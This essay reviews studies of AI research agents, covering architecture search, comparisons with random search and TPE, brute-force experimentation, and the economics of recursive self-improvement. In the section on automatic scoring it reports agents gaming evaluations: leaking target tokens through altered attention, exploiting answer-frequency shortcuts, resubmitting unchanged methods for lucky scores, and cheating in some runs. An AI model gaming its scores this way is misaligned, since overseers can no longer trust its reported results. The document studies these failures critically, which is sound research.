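Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that research agents do more than tune numbers, which an optimizer like TPE could do instead. The argument is based on 10,469 experiments run over 27 days. Two agents, using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked for the best way to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Each candidate network had a backbone, which turns video frames into features, and an encoder, which combines the features over time. The backbones were pretrained models whose weights stayed fixed, so each experiment trained only the later parts.

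Li measured how much of the variation in scores depended on the combination of backbone and encoder:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g (\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of experiment $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the average of all scores, and combination $g$ has $n_g$ experiments with an average score of $\bar{y}_g$. In 838 experiments that ran after Li fixed several bugs, $\eta^2$ was 0.94. Li concludes that architecture explained 94 percent of the variance and that the agents were doing genuine architecture search.

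The 94 percent figure mostly reflects the choice of pretrained backbone. All of the 100 best experiments used V-JEPA 2, the only backbone trained on video, while 92 of the 100 worst used versions of DINOv3, an image model. Among the experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 percent of the variance. The figure also depends on how often the agents tried each combination. It fell to 50 percent when Li included an equal number of experiments from each combination.

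Choosing a video model for a video task is sensible, but it is very different from designing a network. The agents also spent about the first ten days on image models before making that choice. Picking at random among the six backbones would probably have led to a trial of V-JEPA 2 within the first ten experiments, but only if someone had already put it on the list.

Li reports two sets of validation scores that need to be reconciled before we can judge how well the agents searched. Li gives the best result as an average precision of 0.9245, where 1 means the model ranks every collision above every other video. But in the comparison with random search, the agents reach 0.985 after 50 experiments and 0.990 after 500. These scores can't all be from the same test, because 0.9245 would not be the best. They may come from different splits of the data.

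Networks that Li drew at random from the whole space reached 0.965 after 50 experiments, 0.020 below the agents. Another problem with this comparison is that Li started counting the agents' experiments after the last bug fix, when the agents had already seen the results of more than 7,000 earlier ones, while the random search started with no results. When Li shuffled the agents' later experiments into random order, the best of the first 50 averaged 0.988, slightly better than in the agents' chosen order. So the agents may have proposed a good set of experiments, but they did not run the best ones first.

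Li also developed Orze, the software that ran the agents, and so has an interest in the result. A second dataset adds less support than the paper suggests, because the 31 experiments on it were random and no agent discovered anything in them. Li nevertheless takes the result on that dataset, where a different backbone did best, as confirmation that the agents discover architectures.

The bugs may be the most useful finding for anyone who hopes to make progress by running large numbers of experiments. One caused 8,730 experiments to run on a contaminated test set. Others made the software ignore the agents' choice of loss function and pooling method. The agents kept proposing experiments without finding these bugs, and people eventually found them. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245 over the three days of repairs.

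### Tuning settings or designing algorithms

Two other studies looked at whether agents propose new methods or adjust existing ones. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had language models propose ideas in ordinary language, turned each idea into code automatically, and returned the results to the model. In each round, the model combined successful earlier ideas and proposed some deliberately different ones. One task was to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The other was to train a model on mathematics problems with an improved version of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question.

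When GPT-5 received the results of earlier experiments, its best idea was significantly better than the best of the same number of ideas it proposed without feedback. This is evidence that an agent can learn from a written record, although LLAMBO apparently failed to learn from memory errors.

Most ideas from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were algorithmic, which means they needed new code and not just different settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tuned settings more often. On the language-model task, GPT-5's algorithmic ideas had a much higher average loss than its changes to settings (3.89 compared with 3.25), but the best of them had a lower loss (3.170 compared with 3.195). Algorithmic ideas therefore suit a search that can discard its failures. On the mathematics task, however, the best result came from tuning. Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler version of GRPO worked better, then adjusted that version's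 settings until accuracy reached 69.4 percent, up from 48.0.

The best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment had reached 68.8 percent. On the language-model task, the search reduced training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, whereas contributors to a public competition had reduced it to 2.1. Those contributors had been building on one another's work for a long time, and the search had only ten rounds. Even so, the starting code was far behind the best that people had found, so improving it did not mean advancing the field.

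Newer models do better at this kind of work, but they still often avoid changing the algorithm. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems in August, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Each had four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. The researchers then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measured the result with a test the agent could not use.

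Every result was converted to a scale where 0 is the score of a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the score of the project's original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect score. The average was 0.166, and the best system, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two-fifths of attempts scored below 0.1, which means they made the project worse or produced no working model. The distance from 1 is less informative because a perfect score is impossible on some tasks. On one task, a model would have to predict every word of ordinary text with certainty.

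A few tasks account for much of the success. In one, agents train a model to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The original project used reinforcement learning, but some agents generated puzzles, computed the best moves and trained the model to imitate them, which gave a perfect score. Without this task, the average for Opus 5 falls from 0.250 to about 0.205. On several other tasks, including the supervised training of a programming model, hardly any agent improved on the original.

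Of the 263 submissions that made an identifiable change, 141 altered only things like the length of training, its settings or which version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed the learning algorithm, through its loss function, update rule, data or source of supervision. Those 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Chi and colleagues point out that stronger systems changed the algorithm more often, so this gap does not measure the effect of changing it. When the systems used more computation to reason, the share of submissions that changed the algorithm rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

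These figures seem to conflict with the large share of algorithmic ideas that Si and colleagues found, but the two studies counted different things. Si and colleagues counted every idea a model proposed and classed any change that needed new code as algorithmic. Chi and colleagues judged only the final submission and would count a new training schedule as a change of settings, even if it took a lot of code.

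Chi and colleagues also cite the experiments on Karpathy's task as evidence that agents editing code behave like a search over settings and lose to TPE and CMA-ES. The claim that they lose is too strong for Opus 4.6, which tied with TPE and had a slightly better average than CMA-ES. But neither study suggests that agents have made the classical methods useless.

### Whether an agent's knowledge is human knowledge

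Agents may owe much of their advantage over random search to what they learned from human text. If this is the kind of human knowledge that Sutton warns against in the bitter lesson, agents are another knowledge-based method and should eventually plateau. If it is a product of learning at scale, they are closer to the methods he favors.

Research agents can be seen as supporting the bitter lesson because their language models gain knowledge from general training with a lot of computation. When Centaur changed a batch size from 61 to 64, it used what its language model had learned about which sizes suit the hardware, rather than a rule written by a programmer. Sutton warns against building in researchers' understanding of one problem, but a language model can suggest changes to a video classifier, an optimizer or a reinforcement-learning method without anyone designing a new search space for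 each. Its knowledge can also improve as developers train larger models. On Karpathy's task, the code-editing agent's result improved from 0.9910 with the smallest Qwen model to 0.9814 with the larger one and 0.9770 with Opus 4.6, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did not fit this trend.

Rogers's objection to language models applies here too. The model learned from experiments, papers and code that people produced, so an agent that beats random search may be evidence of the value of human research rather than of how well automated search works. The results for Sara are consistent with this, since it beat standard optimizers only when it received knowledge about the problem.

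The origin of an idea can be hard to trace. Si and colleagues found that models sometimes proposed ideas very similar to recent papers without looking anything up. Opus 4.5, for example, suggested mixing each token with the two or three before it, much as Canon layers do. But Primer's developers had already published a similar operation, found by their evolutionary search. A language model could have learned the idea from a human-written paper about a program's discovery.

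An agent therefore learns its knowledge by a general method, but that knowledge comes mostly from humans, and Sutton does not say in his essay which of these matters more. The more practical question is whether this knowledge, whatever its source, eventually holds the agent back, as he expects built-in knowledge to do.

Some signs suggest that it does. The agent limited to 14 settings stayed close to the values Karpathy had chosen and did worse than random search. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, although Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over the ten rounds. This resembles the lock-in that Sutton described to Patel.

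An obvious remedy is to train the model on the results of experiments, so that it learns from experience as well as text. Si and colleagues tried this with a smaller language model, using reinforcement learning with the results of its ideas as the reward. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea was no better. The model learned to repeat easy, safe ideas. On the language-model task, two simple ones made up 51 of its 128 proposals at the start and 119 by the end. The researchers think a different training method might avoid this, since the one they used rewards a high average and research depends on the best result.

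A better test would separate what an agent already knows from what it learns during a search. Researchers could repeat the comparison on Karpathy's task but replace the names of the 14 settings with meaningless labels and rescale their values. TPE would do as well as before if the rescaling preserved the shape of each range, because it never uses the names. If the agent fell to the level of random search, its earlier success would have depended on what people had already discovered about learning rates and batch sizes. If it still did as well as TPE, it would be learning from its own experiments.

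## Whether automated research can win by running more experiments

Research agents may make faster progress than people, even if they choose experiments less well, if they can run far more of them. In May 2026 Jiaxin Wen, who worked on two of Anthropic's studies of research agents, suggested that human research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing, may win with little computation but not with much. In 2025 the first version of the paper on ASI-ARCH, a system that searches for architectures, had gone further, announcing a scaling law for scientific discovery in which more computation brings more breakthroughs.

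### How volume could make up for weaker judgment

Brute search means seeking progress mainly by testing many candidates. Its defenders can concede that people have better judgment and still argue for it, because the number of researchers grows slowly while a laboratory can run as many agents as its computers allow. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that thousands of parallel agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

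Suppose researchers test 100 of their own ideas, and agents with weaker judgment test ideas whose results have the same spread but a lower average. If the results follow a bell curve and the agents' average is one standard deviation lower, the agents need about 2,600 tests for their best result to match the researchers' best. If their average is two standard deviations lower, they need about 170,000. Enough computation always closes the gap, as Wen suggests, but the amount needed rises very quickly with the size of the gap. Agents that learned from each result would need far fewer tests.

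The case for brute search depends on four premises:

1. Software can score progress automatically.
2. Cheap tests predict results at large scale.
3. Laboratories can afford experiments in very large numbers.
4. Proposals keep improving as results come in.

Architecture search relied on the same four, so its record is a useful test of each.

### ASI-ARCH's 1,773 experiments

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the revised ASI-ARCH paper, describes a system that searches for better forms of linear attention. Linear attention replaces the transformer's comparison of every pair of words with a fixed-size memory that the network updates as it processes text. Language models propose a design, write its code, fix the code if training fails, and analyze the results for the next round. The models can also use about 150 notes that the researchers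 drew from roughly 100 papers on the subject.

Each design had to beat DeltaNet, a human-designed linear attention network. The system tested very small models first and enlarged only some of those that passed.

| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Designs trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

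At the smallest size, 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues count 105 of the roughly 150 designs in the second stage as state of the art. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, less than 4 percent of what Zoph and Le used in 2016.

The score that guided the search was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right]$$

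where the two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet, $\sigma$ squeezes each into a limited range, and $J$ is a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. A third of the score was therefore an opinion about the design.

The best of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points on the average of 14 benchmarks. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. But small differences in this average are hard to interpret. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, mostly because of a single benchmark. Perplexity is better evidence that the finalists are improvements, since all five predicted Wikipedia text more accurately than DeltaNet did.

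After the first version of *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* was posted on Hacker News, one reader asked whether thousands of rounds of selection would overfit the benchmarks. Results in the revised version suggest that this happened to some extent. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.29 on six new ones.

The finalists also processed 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet during training and needed 42 to 99 percent more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text. DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 percent more text in the time the finalists took, so some of their advantage might disappear if all the models trained for the same time.

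### Why a straight line is weak evidence of a scaling law

The scaling claim is based on a graph in which the number of state-of-the-art designs rises almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. Xu and colleagues no longer mention a scaling law in their abstract, but they still think the graph confirms that breakthroughs increase steadily with computation.

A search that learned nothing could produce the same graph. If every experiment has the same probability $p$ of yielding a design that passes, the expected number of successes after $N$ experiments is $pN$, a straight line. Here $p$ would be about 6 percent. Each design also had to beat the same existing baselines, not the best design found so far, so the number of successes could double while the best design hardly improved.

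Scaling laws for training describe how good one model becomes. The equivalent for research would show how the best design at full size improves as the number of experiments grows. If the candidates are independent, that improvement slows quickly. The leading candidates in ASI-ARCH's pool kept improving in both loss and benchmark scores, which is more relevant than the number of designs found. However, those results came from models with 20 million weights.

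### Whether software can score progress

Architecture search had an automatic score, validation accuracy, from the start. Its decline in language models therefore shows that having a score is not enough. Many research questions have no such score, which is a further problem for research agents. The agents have done best on questions that have one.

Wen and colleagues gave nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of training a strong language model with labels from a weaker one. They measured success as

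$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

where $P$ is the strong model's performance after this training, $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's performance, and $P_{\text{strong}}$ is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a total of about $18,000 for 800 hours of agent time.

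Anthropic's later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more problems by having agents train ten undesirable behaviors, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), out of small language models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Software then measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed on each of several benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so it was zero if any benchmark did not improve. The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96 percent, for exploiting flaws in how someone measures a goal.

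For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each given up to eight hours, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviors. The agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human ideas closed 20 percent.

The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed, whereas the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behavior and kept the best. They tried 163 for deception, and the best of 163 draws from a bell curve is about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so the agents would probably have won even if their typical idea was no better than a researcher's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers could not revise their ideas, and treat the result mainly as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the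 benchmarks and refine what the agents find.

The brute-search claim, however, depends on this advantage in volume. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the GPUs, and a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher working for eight hours. The experiment supports the claim that running many experiments can beat a single informed guess. To test volume against researchers' taste, it would also have to let the researchers see their results and try again.

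Automatic scoring encourages agents to look for shortcuts. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics task, agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could do well without using the weak model's labels. Si and colleagues had to change their evaluation because language models had repeatedly altered the attention mechanism to give the model being trained access to the words it was supposed to predict. Chen and colleagues detected and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, a tactic that would help them in a search that keeps only the highest score. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting.

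### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on questions that no program could grade. It used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for language model calls, additional GPU credits and web access to write its own paper on each question. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

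The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. They then dismissed their hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

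Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading and might have preferred their own approach. But the results contrast sharply with those on tasks with a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which agents reportedly beat the human record for training a small language model quickly. Si and colleagues' earlier search had been far behind on the same kind of task.

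Human review would not easily supply the missing score. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. With a score this noisy, an agent could get papers accepted by submitting many of them. A more serious concern, which the UK AI Security Institute raises about automated alignment research, is that optimization can concentrate an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Running more experiments would then produce more errors that convince reviewers, along with more real findings.

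### Whether small tests predict large-scale results

Architecture search was held back a lot by small tests that didn't reliably predict performance at larger sizes, as the Evolved Transformer's poor results at those sizes showed. Research agents also work mostly on small models, and the evidence on how well their discoveries transfer to larger ones is mixed.

Chen and colleagues tried the best method for each of the ten behaviors on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted in every case. In an early experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the unfinished model came close to the released version on the ten behaviors, although these are only part of what developers train a model to do.

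Wen and colleagues had less success when they applied one of their agents' best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The idea relied on the strong model having clear preferences between answers before any training, and those preferences were too weak on the production data. They think they may have measured the preferences badly. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

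One reason to expect better transfer here than in architecture search is that most of these methods adjust a model that has already learned its general abilities, and the change in size was modest. A model with a new architecture has to be trained from scratch, and the architecture may then have to work in a model hundreds of times as large.

Extrapolating from several sizes can help with that problem. *ArchSpace* (2026) fits scaling laws to two families of language models and predicts the loss at up to ten times the most computation used in the fit, with an average error of 0.32 percent. But in the earlier worked example, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 reduced the loss by only about 0.3 percent. Errors of this size could hide the entire benefit of a tenfold larger search, unless they affected competing designs equally and canceled out. The best learning rate was also harder to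 predict than the loss, so an unfamiliar design may need its own tuning before anyone can judge it fairly.

*Predictable Scaling* (2026) avoids some of this error by predicting the difference in loss between two designs instead of the loss of each. On two models, this method correctly ranked the proposed changes whose effects stood out from the noise, using 79 to 88 percent less computation. The paper recommends checking selected candidates at full scale for newer architectures, where its assumptions are untested. Tay and colleagues' results also suggest more caution with unusual designs. Brute search is therefore easiest to trust when it looks for small improvements.

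### The supply of computation for experiments

Laboratories can easily afford thousands of tests that take five or thirty minutes. Tests that resemble the training of a leading model take far more computation. If a laboratory has computation $X$ for experiments, and each test takes a fraction $f$ of the computation $T$ in the final training run, the number of tests it can afford is

$$N = \frac{X}{fT}$$

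A laboratory that uses as much computation for experiments as for its final training run can test 10,000 designs with a ten-thousandth of that computation each, but only ten designs with a tenth each.

Cheaper computation does not necessarily increase this number. Laboratories have generally used it to train larger models, so $T$ grows along with $X$. If both grow tenfold and the tests have to grow in proportion to the final model, $N$ stays the same. In Sutton's chess example, by contrast, a computer that is ten times as fast can evaluate ten times as many positions. The comparison with chess works better for research that people can test on small models, whatever the size of the final one.

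Time is a second limit. Agents can run experiments in parallel, but each round has to finish before anyone can build on its results. A year fits about 105,000 rounds if each takes five minutes, but only 26 if each takes two weeks. Since search gains most when improvements accumulate over many rounds, adding computers can't fully make up for slow experiments.

The same constraints affect forecasts in which AI systems improve AI at an ever-increasing rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs become inputs to its later development, from self-sustaining acceleration. AI has long had feedback loops. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training computation. The paper derives conditions for this that depend on elasticities,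 which measure the percentage growth in an output when an input grows by 1 percent, whereas some writers have assumed that fully automating AI research would be sufficient.

A simple model illustrates how such a condition works. Let $A$ be the quality of AI systems, $L$ the amount of research labor and $K$ the computation for experiments, and suppose that $A$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha} A^{-\beta}$$

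Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labor relative to experiments, and $\beta$ measures how quickly progress becomes harder. Suppose agents do all the research, so that $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, while $K$ stays fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\alpha-\beta}$, and progress accelerates only if $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. If research depends heavily on experiments, $\alpha$ is small and progress may slow even if every researcher is automated.

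This model favors automation by assuming that labor can substitute for experiments without limit. An agent can think harder before a training run, but at some point it has to test whether the design works. If some minimum number of experiments is necessary, additional agents eventually contribute nothing, and the growth rate falls as $A^{-\beta}$.

### Better choice of experiments

The usual reply is that agents could get more out of each experiment. An agent with good research taste skips tests that would probably fail or whose results it could predict, so the same computers produce more useful information. In the model, this multiplies $K$ by some factor $h$. Doubling $h$ once makes research faster by a factor of $2^{1-\alpha}$, but it does not change whether progress later speeds up or slows down. For that, $h$ has to keep growing as AI systems improve. If it grows as $A^{\tau}$, progress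 accelerates when

$$\alpha + \tau(1-\alpha) > \beta$$

A single improvement in judgment is therefore not enough to support the reply. Agents may also have to run experiments to acquire good judgment, and some of what they learn will become outdated as the field changes.

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of experiments can make a large difference. They compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37.4 percent of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3 percent. ASI-ARCH's best design reduced DeltaNet's training loss by 6.4 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for OpenEvolve's. But most of ASI-ARCH's advantage came from checks and procedures that people had written for this particular kind of search.

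A newer project tried far fewer designs and tested each one more thoroughly. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used 16 agents running GPT-6 Astra, with a limit of 80 research rounds. Each model in the search had 150 million weights and trained on about 15 billion tokens. By the standard estimate, which multiplies weights by tokens, each test took more than 100 times as much computation as one of ASI-ARCH's first-stage tests. The whole search could use up to about five times as much computation as ASI-ARCH's first stage, with less than a twentieth as many experiments.

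Before each experiment, one agent reviewed the mathematics and feasibility of the proposal and another its novelty and research value. The design also had to train at a reasonable speed, taking less than 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline. The system chose which agent would make the next proposal by computing for each agent $i$

$$u_i = \bar{r}_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}}$$

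and picking the highest value. The first term is the agent's average reward. The second is larger for agents with few past attempts $N_i$, so that the system does not neglect them, and $c$ controls how much this matters. Recent attempts count more than old ones in both terms. An agent earned a reward only for improving on the team's best design so far, a stricter standard than ASI-ARCH's fixed baseline.

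Liu and colleagues then trained a version of the best design with 1.3 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens. It beat Gated DeltaNet-2, the human-designed baseline, in every category of evaluation. They adjusted the amount of text so that every model used the same amount of computation in training, which avoids one weakness in ASI-ARCH's comparison. When they gave all agents an equal chance to propose, the same number of rounds produced a worse design. This is good evidence that the choice of experiments matters when each one takes a lot of computation. It does not show that 80 careful tests beat 1,773 quick ones, because the two projects used different language models and baselines.

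### Whether proposals keep improving

The older search methods improved for longest when their search spaces left room for improvement. Agents that write code are not confined to a fixed space, but they can still end up trying only a narrow set of ideas.

When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own predictions. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the agents explored more approaches, improved faster and ended with a better result. Liu and colleagues similarly gave each agent a background in a different discipline, such as streaming algorithms or the theory of dynamical systems. Without these backgrounds, the search stopped improving early. Agents also made less progress when they could not keep private records of their earlier work, even though they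 could still see everyone's results.

In all these cases, adding more agents of the same kind would probably have produced more of the same ideas. The number of independent candidates in the earlier calculation is therefore much smaller than the number of experiments. Having varied ideas matters as much as running many experiments, and people supplied much of that variety by writing the directions and backgrounds.

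It is less clear that people have to supply the ideas. Chen and colleagues started some searches from a human researcher's proposal and told the agents to implement it faithfully before trying anything else. These searches did no better than those in which the agents chose their own starting point. However, all the agents had read a survey of published methods, so the experiment compared researchers' new ideas with published ones and did not test whether agents can do without human knowledge.

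ASI-ARCH depended on the literature too. A language model classified the origin of each component in its designs. In the 105 most successful designs, it attributed 48.6 percent of components to human papers, 44.8 percent to the system's earlier experiments and 6.6 percent to original ideas. In the less successful designs, the share from experiments was 37.7 percent. This suggests that the system benefited from its own results, though the evidence is weak because it relies on a language model's classifications. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and learning algorithms, and its architecture search again begins with about 150 notes from 100 papers.

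The successful designs mostly combined familiar components such as gates and convolutions. About 78 percent of the successful designs that ASI-ARCH found after its first 900 experiments were direct modifications of a design from those 900. The later experiments therefore mostly produced variations on early successes rather than long chains of successive improvements. This is a reasonable way to find many good designs, but it offers little evidence that the best ones would keep improving with ten times as many experiments.

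The two agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. They requested dozens of AI reviews of their drafts, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. The agents that Meng and colleagues tested were also reluctant to buy experimental results, and spent on average 8 to 44 percent of the full price. A larger budget would not have helped agents like these until they learned what to spend it on.
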